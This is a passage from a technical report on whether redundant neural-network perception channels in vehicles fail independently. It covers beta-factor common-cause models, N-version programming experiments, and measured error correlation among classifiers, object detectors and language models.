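| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

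The new values are two to four times the earlier ones, which came mostly from expert judgment and nuclear data. At a β of 15 percent, the two pumps would fail together on 1.5 demands in 10,000, three times as often as at 5 percent. SINTEF's later handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), bases its updated β values on the same study.

β varied widely between installations, from 5 to 40 percent for shutdown valves, the group with the most failures. On one installation, every dangerous hidden failure of a fire damper was part of a common-cause event, while other installations had no common-cause events for some kinds of equipment. Hauge and colleagues therefore advise users to adjust the average β values to local conditions.

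The estimate of β also depends on the method used. Level transmitters had 54 failures, 13 of them in three common-cause events that affected nine, two and two devices. Three ways of estimating β from these counts gave 24, 13 and 18 percent, mainly because they give different weight to the event with nine failures. The third method also needs the size of the group at risk, which the researchers assumed to be nine because the records did not contain it. For fire dampers, the same method gave 37 percent, but the researchers judged this too high and recommended 20 percent.

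If β can vary eightfold between installations for one type of valve, a value from one pair of neural networks is weak evidence about another pair. The SINTEF figures still give a sense of scale. A β of 1 percent for two detectors that share a backbone and labeling guideline would be far below the average for any of these kinds of hardware, so claiming it would require direct evidence.

### Does the model apply to learned components at all?

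Many engineers estimate β using the method in the standard IEC 61508. Annex D of Part 6 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2010) covers "hardware-related common cause failures". The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Govardhan Rao notes that a 2024 update to another part of the standard left the β method unchanged, and calls for measures that address newer technologies such as artificial intelligence.

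One could conclude that β has no meaning for A and B because there is no failure rate λ for it to divide. Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures, which come from natural wear, from systematic failures, which come from errors in specification, design, operation or maintenance. IEC 61508 requires a number only for random hardware failures and handles systematic ones through good practice, according to the 2010 handbook by Hauge and colleagues. A missed pedestrian is normally a systematic failure. The network had the weakness when it left the factory, as did every copy, and did not break at some later moment on the road.

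This objection separates hardware failures too sharply from systematic ones. The same handbook treats systematic failures as the source of common-cause failures and assumes that random hardware failures are independent. It points out that Annex D therefore already quantifies some systematic failures. SINTEF's researchers likewise counted some valve faults toward β even though wear did not cause them. In one common-cause event, 11 valves failed to close because someone had installed a type that opens when it loses power or pressure, where the design needed one that closes. In another, four valves closed with help from the pressure in the pipeline but stuck in a test without it.

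A failure probability also does not require a component that breaks at random, since chance can enter through the demands. An operating profile is the set of frequencies with which different kinds of demand occur in use. Let π(x) be the frequency of a demand x, described down to the exact sensor readings, and let a(x) be 1 if channel A fails on it and 0 if A works. Define b(x) in the same way for channel B. Then

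P(A fails) = Σ π(x)a(x)

P(both fail) = Σ π(x)a(x)b(x)

The sums run over all possible demands. Although each network's behavior is fixed, both probabilities are well defined, as is the share of A's failures on which B also fails. An engineer can estimate all three from a sample of encounters that follows the profile. The equations do not require a failure rate per hour, wear, or a sudden shock.

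The drawback is that β now describes two particular networks under one operating profile, rather than a type of component. A handbook could list an average β for gas detectors, but there is no corresponding value for "a camera network and a lidar network". Retraining channel A can change β by changing a(x), and driving in a foggier city can change it by changing π(x).

Annex D's equations suit a pair of networks once p is a probability per demand, but its checklist converts hardware precautions into a value for β, and the argument above does not justify that conversion for trained models. The engineer has to estimate β for networks A and B from the failures they have in common, and re-estimate it after an update to either network or a change in where the vehicle drives.

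## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

A faulty program, like a trained network with fixed weights, fails whenever an input triggers the fault. Every copy fails on the same input, so running two copies gives no protection against it. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system compares the outputs or takes a vote. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the method to 1978.

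### The test of independence

Supporters of multi-version programming assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Some argued that each version could then be less reliable, because voting would compensate. Others wanted to test two versions against each other without working out the correct answers, because they thought the two were unlikely to contain the same fault. One proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. In 1986, Knight and Leveson collected these arguments and tested the assumption behind them in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then the Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps.

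Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results for an input differed from those of a reference program.

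The versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while only about 127 such inputs would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level by a wide margin.

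In their counts, the average version failed on 702 inputs in a million, and the average pair failed together on 13. A 1oo2 system would therefore have failed about 54 times less often than a single version, compared with about 1,900 times less often if the versions had failed independently. The second version failed on about 1.8 percent of the first one's failures, which is the conditional failure probability.

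Individual pairs differed widely from this average. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all 323. Another Virginia–Irvine pair failed together on 15 inputs, close to the 11 expected if failures were independent. Three-version systems with majority voting were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, but some were less reliable than some single versions (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

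About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one version. For example, each version had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Versions that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but joint failures on only eight inputs.

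The versions were short programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues report that later experiments gave similar results.

### Some inputs are harder than others

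*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already offered a mathematical explanation. It treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process could produce. Its difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input x. If 30 percent of the possible versions fail on an input, its difficulty is 0.3.

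Suppose two teams work in complete isolation, so that the two draws are independent. On a particular input x, both versions fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the operating profile gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty and Var(θ) is its variance. The first term on the right of the second equation is the probability of a joint failure under independence. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, and in that case versions built by isolated teams fail together more often than independence predicts.

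For example, let 99 percent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and 1 percent a difficulty of 0.5. Then

p = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

P(both fail) = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

If the versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability p², or about 0.000036. They fail together about 70 times as often. A failure of the first version raises the probability that the input is hard from 1 percent to 83 percent, so the second version then fails with a probability of about 42 percent. β and ρ are also close to 42 percent in this example, although the teams shared only the task.

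Removing every failure on the easy inputs would reduce each version's failure probability from 0.006 to 0.005 but leave the joint probability at 0.0025. Halving each version's failure probability on the hard inputs would cut the joint probability to about a quarter of its value. A team that improves its average score by fixing easy cases may therefore barely reduce the probability that the versions fail together.

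Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many extra versions this dependence could require. They assumed that a version fails on an average of two inputs in 10,000 and that no input makes more than 10 percent of versions fail. With majority voting, five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion if failures were independent, but under their model it takes 17. They chose these failure rates for illustration and did not measure them.

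### Building the versions differently

The two teams need not use the same process. One can use a different programming language, algorithm or test method, which gives it a difficulty function of its own. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for process A tend to be hard for process B. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If each process in the example above has its own hard 1 percent of inputs, how often the versions fail together depends on how much the two sets overlap.

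| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million inputs | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,501 | 70 times |
| 10% | 260 | 7 times |
| 1% | 36 | equal |
| 0% | 11 | 0.3 times |

If A and B share no hard inputs, the joint failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the value under independence. But this advantage disappears once 1 percent of A's hard inputs are also hard for B. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but the later review calls the second case rather contrived.

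Mixing processes usually helps even when the covariance is positive. For any input, θ_Aθ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so a mixed pair cannot fail together more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still do worse than the better of those two pairs if one process produces much less reliable versions. This result does not hold for two-out-of-three voting, where using different processes can make the system worse.

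### Programs written by coding agents

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages into 69 attempts, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

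This is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students. But the count includes each input only once, however many programs fail on it. The published figures imply that 16 of the agents' programs failed on the same 419 inputs. An average pair therefore failed together on at least 44 inputs in a million, or about 11 percent of an average program's failures. For the students' programs, the share was 1.8 percent, so by this measure the agents' programs shared more of their failures.

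Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million.

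In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three ways of prompting. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent, 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

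Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary tests from edge cases so that a few difficult tests would not dominate their measure of dependence. This helps show whether two programs share weaknesses beyond those that most programs have. However, a safety assessment of a redundant system must include the difficult inputs, because they can cause most of the system's joint failures.

Both studies tested programs, not trained channels. Although a language model wrote the code, the faults were errors in logic and geometry. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, learns its weaknesses from labeled examples.

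### From programming teams to training runs

The difficulty model can also describe trained networks, because it does not depend on who or what produces a version. The development process then consists of the training data, labels, network architecture, training settings and a random seed, which is the number that determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Training again with a new seed draws another version from the same process. θ(x) is the fraction of such networks that would miss pedestrian x.

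The model's difficulty measure, θ, is easier to estimate for networks than for programs. Littlewood and colleagues consider θ practically impossible to estimate for a new system, because it would take many independently written programs. But a developer can retrain a detector 20 times with different seeds and count how many of the networks miss each pedestrian. If the guideline for labeling the training data leaves out people on scooters but the test labels include them, nearly all 20 networks may miss these people, and their estimated difficulty would then be close to 1.

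For channels A and B, x must represent the whole encounter, because a camera image and a lidar range image are different inputs. Darkness makes an encounter harder for the camera but not for the lidar, which supplies its own light. A pedestrian almost hidden behind a parked car is hard for both. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different physical measurements does not by itself make design faults independent, because the same situations may still be hard to process.

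The translation becomes strained when the channels share something that could have turned out differently. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes two independent draws, but one labeling vendor makes one set of mistakes, which reaches both channels. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, add a third term for such shared influences:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + E[Cov(θ_A, θ_B | x)]

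In the third term, the difficulties vary with the outcome of the shared influence while the input x stays fixed. Suppose a vendor has a 10 percent chance of misreading the guideline on scooter riders. A channel trained on the resulting labels misses half of these riders, while a channel trained on correct labels misses one in 1,000. If the channels use separate vendors, each with the same chance of misreading the guideline, the probability that both miss a given rider is 0.0026. If they share a vendor, it is 0.025, almost ten times as high, although each channel is as reliable as before.

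This calculation helps a project manager who is still choosing vendors. Once the labels exist, their mistakes are fixed, and θ for networks trained on those labels already includes their effect. An engineer who estimates θ should therefore state what varied between the networks. Changing only the seed doesn't show how θ would differ with another vendor or dataset.

Choosing between trained networks creates another dependence. Developers often train several networks and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, data held back from training. If they use the same set to select both channels, anything missing from it can leave the same weakness in both. Salako and Strigini describe a similar effect in software, where testing two versions on the same cases makes joint failures more likely than testing them on separate sets of the same kind. Skipping the tests could be worse, since each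 version would keep more faults.

Sharing can also reduce failures. Correcting an error in a common guideline improves both channels, even if it makes their remaining failures more alike. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted their communication with system engineers, and that communication helps catch errors in the requirements.

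### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

The covariance is difficult to estimate for two complex channels. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid having to estimate it by making the second channel so simple that it may contain no faults. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail in a way that matters for safety.

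Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple channel has any fault. The 1oo2 system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one has a fault. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q

Multiplying is valid here even though some demands are harder than others. A failure of the complex channel suggests that the demand is hard, but it does not change the probability that the simple channel contains a fault. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does, which makes the result an upper limit.

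The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the plant required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler. If the probability that the simpler system has a design fault were 1 percent, the two together would fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

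The calculation still has to cover causes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. In the Sizewell example, this doubles the limit to two in 100,000, and improving the simple channel further could at most halve that.

Neither channel A nor channel B could serve as the simple channel. A single failure in testing disproves perfection, and no one could plausibly claim that a trained detector will never miss a pedestrian. The vehicle could instead have a third channel, with no learned components, that brakes whenever lidar detects an object in the vehicle's path within stopping distance. Engineers might be able to prove that this channel's code is correct, but the claim of perfection must also cover the sensor. They would probably have to limit the claim to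 objects above a certain size and reflectivity, and then estimate how often a pedestrian falls outside those limits. The channel would also brake for harmless objects, such as plastic bags.

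## How strongly the errors of neural networks have been found to coincide

The difficulty model predicts that separately trained networks will share failures, but the size of the effect has to be measured experimentally. Since 2019, researchers have trained or collected sets of networks for one task, run them on the same test inputs and counted their shared errors. The image-classification results below date from 2019 to 2021 and are now historical, because the networks were small or have long been surpassed. The results on object detectors and language models are from 2025 and 2026.

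### New seeds and new architectures

In 2021, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small image classifiers for *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They varied whether the two networks learned from the same images or from separate halves of the training set, whether they had the same architecture (two or three convolutional layers), and whether they used the same method to initialize their weights. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times on two datasets, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes).

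Architecture and initialization method made almost no difference to the error correlation ρ. When the networks shared training data, ρ was 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 or 0.74 on the photographs, whether or not the networks had the same architecture or initialization method. Pairs that matched in both still had different random starting weights, so changing only the seed gives about the same ρ as also adding a layer and changing the initialization method.

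Larger networks gave similar results. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured what they call error consistency. Two networks that are each right on 90 percent of images will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of them by chance alone, so the measure subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same images. If both have the same error rate, κ equals ρ.

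Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On 160 line drawings, the highest κ was 0.79, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from a different design family. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.71 between a standard network and one with feedback connections that was designed to imitate primate vision.

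On the same images, the average κ was 0.33 between pairs of people, but only about 0.07 between the standard network and people. If networks failed together only because some images are hard for anyone, people would fail on those images too. Much of the networks' shared difficulty must therefore come from how they learn or from their shared training set. The images were deliberately unnatural, though, and the gap may be smaller on ordinary street scenes.

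Networks that fail together also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* includes two networks that differed only in the number of bits they used for intermediate values. They misclassified 42 and 49 of 10,000 handwritten digits. The published percentages imply that both were wrong on 24 digits, and on 21 of those they gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would have exposed only three of the 24 coincident failures.

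### Why error rates have to match

Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (2019), compared different algorithms on the same kind of digits. A neural network made 109 errors on 10,000 images. A second network with extra layers made 89 errors, 46 of them on images the first also got wrong. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, made 293 errors, 82 of them shared with the first network.

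The random forest failed on 75 percent of the first network's errors, and the second network failed on 42 percent. But the forest made more than three times as many errors as the second network, so it was bound to fail on more of any given set of images. The error correlation, which allows for this, is 0.45 for the forest and 0.46 for the second network. The percentages therefore don't show that a completely different algorithm adds less diversity than a few extra layers.

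Correlation only partly solves the problem. With error rates as unequal as those of the first network and the forest, ρ cannot exceed 0.60 even if the forest fails on every image that the network gets wrong, so a ρ of 0.45 is three quarters of the maximum. It is safest to compare pairs with similar error rates. Where that is impossible, the share of inputs on which both members fail should also be reported, because it determines how often a 1oo2 system fails.

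### Separate training data

In the experiments of Gottschalk and colleagues, only the training data clearly changed ρ. The table compares pairs of networks that differed in architecture and initialization, with and without shared training data. The last two columns follow from the formulas for ρ, assuming that both networks in a pair have the same error rate.

| Task and training data | Error rate | ρ | B wrong, given A wrong | Both wrong |
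|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, shared | 8.9% | 0.71 | 74% | 6.5% |
| Letters, separate | 10.4% | 0.58 | 62% | 6.5% |
| Photographs, shared | 27.9% | 0.74 | 81% | 22.6% |
| Photographs, separate | 33.7% | 0.65 | 77% | 25.9% |

For example, in the second row the conditional failure probability is 0.104 + 0.58 × 0.896, or about 0.62. Two independent networks with the same 10.4 percent error rate would both be wrong on 1.1 percent of the letters, about a sixth of the actual share.

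Separate data lowered ρ in both tasks, but it would not have improved a 1oo2 pair. The networks trained on separate data made more errors, which cancelled the benefit on the letters and outweighed it on the photographs. The paper doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, which is unexpected because every network was reportedly trained on half of the available images.

Other evidence suggests that splitting one dataset between networks has little benefit. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, adding the outputs of two networks, each trained on half of the digits, gave 99.57 percent accuracy, compared with 99.58 percent for one network trained on all the digits. Two halves of one dataset have the same sources, style and labeling habits, so a split mostly gives each network fewer examples of the same things.

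If networks fail together because some inputs are harder than others, as the difficulty model assumes, the correlation should shrink among inputs of similar difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group, ρ fell to 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs when all three factors differed. These values are still too high for the failures to be independent, though uncertainty is only a rough measure of difficulty.

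In the most confident groups, ρ was close to 1. These groups contained few errors, but when one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels in the test set, which would make both networks appear to fail. Either way, the agreement of two confident networks adds little evidence that they are right.

### Training networks to disagree

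Developers can also train two networks together and penalize shared errors. Gottschalk and colleagues added a loss term that grew when one network gave a high probability to the wrong class the other had chosen. A weight set how much this term counted relative to ordinary accuracy.

A moderate weight lowered ρ on the letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined prediction by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5 percent. With the largest weight, ρ fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from more than 91 percent to about 72 percent. Even if ρ were zero, two networks that were each 72 percent accurate would both be wrong on 7.8 percent of letters, more than the 6.5 percent for the ordinary pairs.

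Adding more networks did not remove the shared errors either. Five ordinary networks each misread about 9 percent of the letters, and all five were wrong on about 4 percent. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only a few letters in a million. Training against shared errors reduced the 4 percent to 3 at best, and a heavier penalty raised it to 7. Another loss function penalized the correlation directly and made the correlation negative, but improved the group's performance less than the first method did.

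This kind of penalty applies only to the training examples. If the training set contains no wheelchair users, or the labels omit them, the loss function cannot penalize shared errors on them.

### Different training methods

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 ImageNet classifiers, most of them 74 to 78 percent accurate. It paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with each of the others and counted the images that exactly one of the two got right. At equal accuracy, a higher count means fewer shared errors.

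The count was lowest when only the random initialization changed. It was progressively higher for networks with different training settings (such as the learning rate), a different architecture, or a different training objective, and highest for those trained on a different, much larger dataset. Architecture mattered more here than in the study by Gottschalk and colleagues, whose two designs differed by only one layer. The effects of objective and dataset are hard to separate because the networks that differed most from ResNet-50 tended to have both a different objective and a different dataset.

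Of the models paired with ResNet-50, the most different was ALIGN, which learns by matching images to text. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5 percent of images, ALIGN on 75.5 percent, and the two combined on 83.4 percent. The combination was wrong on 16.6 percent, whereas two networks with these accuracies and independent errors would both be wrong on 5.8 percent. Part of this gap comes from images where one network was right but the other was wrong and more confident, so the combined accuracy doesn't show exactly how often both failed.

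A related model, CLIP, was better at recognizing human-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better at nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because CLIP's training images were collected separately. Independent collection may therefore help where splitting one dataset doesn't, because it changes which things are rare in the training data. One average ρ can also hide large differences between classes, since a pair of models that rarely shares errors on animals may share many on vehicles.

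### Object detectors in simulated traffic

Nagao and Machida tested seven object detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They define two measures for a group of detectors. Let O be everything in an image that a detector correctly found, missed or falsely reported. Then

Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of (errors that all detectors make / O)

Cer_OD = 1 − average over images of (errors that at least one detector makes / O)

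No voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses, so Cov_OD is an upper limit on the system's accuracy. Cer_OD is a lower limit, because a voting rule keeps whatever all the detectors get right.

For two detectors, the two measures also give the fraction of errors that they share. The errors that both make plus the errors that at least one makes add up to the two detectors' total, so

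shared fraction = 2(1 − Cov_OD) / [(1 − Cov_OD) + (1 − Cer_OD)]

YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, two generations of the same family of fast detectors, have a Cov_OD of 0.8445 and a Cer_OD of 0.7499. Their shared fraction is 0.311 / 0.4056, or 77 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| Pair | Average error rate | Shared fraction | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 20% | 77% | 15.6% |
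| YOLOv8n and SSD | 21% | 72% | 15.3% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 19% | 52% | 9.6% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 17% | 51% | 8.7% |
| FCOS and SSD | 20% | 36% | 7.1% |

The first and last pairs have almost the same average error rate, so the comparison between them is at nearly equal accuracy. Choosing FCOS and SSD instead of the two YOLO detectors more than halves the errors that both detectors in a pair make. Independent detectors would share about 20 percent of their errors, and even the best pair shares well more than that, with a ρ of about 0.20.

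The names of two architectures are a poor guide to how many errors they share. SSD shares 72 percent of its errors with YOLOv8n but only 36 percent with FCOS. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same type of backbone, yet they share fewer errors than YOLOv8n and SSD, which have different designs. An engineer would have to test candidate pairs to learn how much their errors overlap.

A third detector helped much less than the second. Adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD reduced the errors common to all the detectors from 7.1 to 5.4 percent. RT-DETR therefore failed on roughly three quarters of the cases where the other two both failed, compared with less than 20 percent overall, an increase that the difficulty model predicts.

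These fractions are not estimates of β for missed pedestrians, because they give extra weight to errors in images with few objects and mix misses with false alarms. Suppose two detectors each make ten misses and ten false alarms, and share eight misses but no false alarms. The shared fraction is 40 percent, but each detector misses 80 percent of the objects that the other misses. For a 1oo2 system, the engineer needs the 80 percent figure. The 2,000 images also come from one driving scenario in one simulated town, so many of them probably show the same objects.

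### Different views of the same scene

A system can also run one network on two different inputs. Machida tried this with the network that made 109 errors on digits. When Machida added a small amount of random noise to the images, the network still failed on 93 of those 109, or 85 percent. It failed on 70 percent after a 20-degree rotation and on 64 percent after a two-pixel shift. The rotated and shifted images also caused hundreds of new errors.

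Nagao and Machida mounted several cameras on the simulated vehicle. YOLOv8n made 80 percent of the same errors on images from two cameras 30 centimeters apart, while YOLOv8n and RT-DETR shared 52 percent of errors on images from one camera. Even with five cameras spread over 1.2 meters, YOLOv8n made 9.7 percent of errors in every view, about the same as the 9.6 percent that the two models shared with a single camera.

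A larger change of view had a larger effect. Gottschalk and colleagues used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and trained five networks, each on images from a different angle. The average ρ was 0.24, far below the 0.67 for five ordinary networks reading letters. But the networks were right only about 75 percent of the time, partly because a digit is hard to read from some angles. Their conditional failure probability was about 43 percent, compared with 25 percent if they had failed independently. Training them to disagree did not help further.

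Channels A and B differ in both network and input. *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) gives a formula for combining the effects of these two differences. Suppose each network is wrong on 20 percent of inputs, the second network fails on half of the first one's errors, and the first network fails again on 40 percent of its errors when given a second input. (The paper calls the 40 percent β, but it is not the beta factor.) A pair would then fail on 10 percent of demands if only the network changed, 8 percent if only the input changed, and 5.5 percent if both did. When both change, a failure of the first network raises the second network's failure probability from 20 to 27.5 percent. In the formula, this rise comes only from the first network being more likely to fail on the second input too. But a pedestrian almost hidden from both sensors could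 be hard for the second network even if the first would have been right on the second input, so the true figure for A and B could be higher.

### Language models

The largest samples come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000 others. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the first set of questions, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In the second set, which had more answer choices, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

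In the second set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher if one company had made both models, and about 8 points higher if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for these factors. In the first set, two models from different companies with average accuracy agreed on about 60 percent of their shared errors. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 74 percent.

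Kim and colleagues measured how often coincident failures are identical, whereas a 1oo2 system depends on how often they occur. Two accurate models can agree on most of their shared errors and still share few errors, so this result does not mean that better models fail together more often. It still matters to anyone who uses agreement as a check, because the errors that remain in better models become harder to detect by comparison. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, since it accepts the wrong answers that it would also have given.

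Models from different companies can make nearly the same errors. One model from Google and one from Writer both missed about 22 percent of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The rule from He and Yu, which treats unknown dependencies as shared, would have been right in this case.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models' errors coincide, because almost any model is prone to certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would match anyway. To try to predict shared failures without test questions, they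 measured how much better two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together than separately, which shows how many patterns the texts share. They corrected this measure for differences in how often each character appeared.

The score for correlated failure, where zero means chance, was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the most different fifth of pairs. Differences in the meaning of the texts had almost no effect on the score. After Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy, the relationship between textual difference and correlated failure had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was clear on only four, and the average rank correlation was only −0.22. The method could help to choose which pairs to test first, but its predictions for individual pairs are too weak to replace testing. It is also unclear how the method would apply to detectors,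 which output boxes instead of text.

Asking one model the same question many times is the language-model equivalent of changing only the seed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers, 50 per question, collected by 53 people in a graduate course. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the graduate-level science questions. That answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions. A smaller version repeated itself less but was about as accurate. In a smaller exploratory test, GPT models and two of three Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

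### How much each kind of diversity helped

The table shows the main image results on one scale. The third column gives the share of one network's errors that the other also makes, and the last column gives the share expected if the two networks' errors were independent.

| What differed | Task | Errors in common | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | letters | 74% | 9% |
| Seed, architecture and initialization | letters | 74% | 9% |
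| The same, plus training data | letters | 62% | 10% |
| Camera position | simulated traffic | 80% | 19% |
| Detector model | simulated traffic | 36–77% | 17–23% |
| Viewing angle | 3D digits | 43% | 25% |

The rows for different tasks are not strictly comparable, but changing the seed or moving the camera slightly clearly reduced shared errors the least, while using well-chosen detectors or very different views reduced them the most. No change brought shared errors down to the level expected of independent networks without a large loss of accuracy.

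Toy datasets are useful for ranking such changes, because researchers can train hundreds of small networks with little compute and vary one thing at a time. The levels of coincidence measured on them are less trustworthy, because classifying a centered digit is much simpler than finding a pedestrian in a street, and a still image cannot show how long a miss lasts. The error rates are also far too high for any vehicle.

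The digit experiments give little evidence that errors coincide less as they become rarer. The networks in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* were wrong on less than half a percent of images, about a twentieth of the error rate on the letters, yet still shared about half of their errors. If two pedestrian detectors had a ρ as low as 0.2, like FCOS and SSD, adding the second would make missed pedestrians at most about five times rarer, however reliable each detector was.

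None of these experiments paired a camera with a lidar. The physical difference between the sensors could bring ρ for channels A and B below 0.2, but the channels' shared backbone and labels could raise it. Until someone counts how often both channels miss in the same encounter, an engineer has no experimental basis for assuming a β of a few percent.

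## Shared training data, annotation guidelines and labeling vendors

One vendor labeled the training data for channels A and B under one guideline, so both networks may have learned to treat the same people as background. This can happen if the same situation is missing from both datasets, the guideline excludes people the system needs to detect, annotators repeat the same error, or one model labeled both datasets automatically.

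### How datasets make both channels fail

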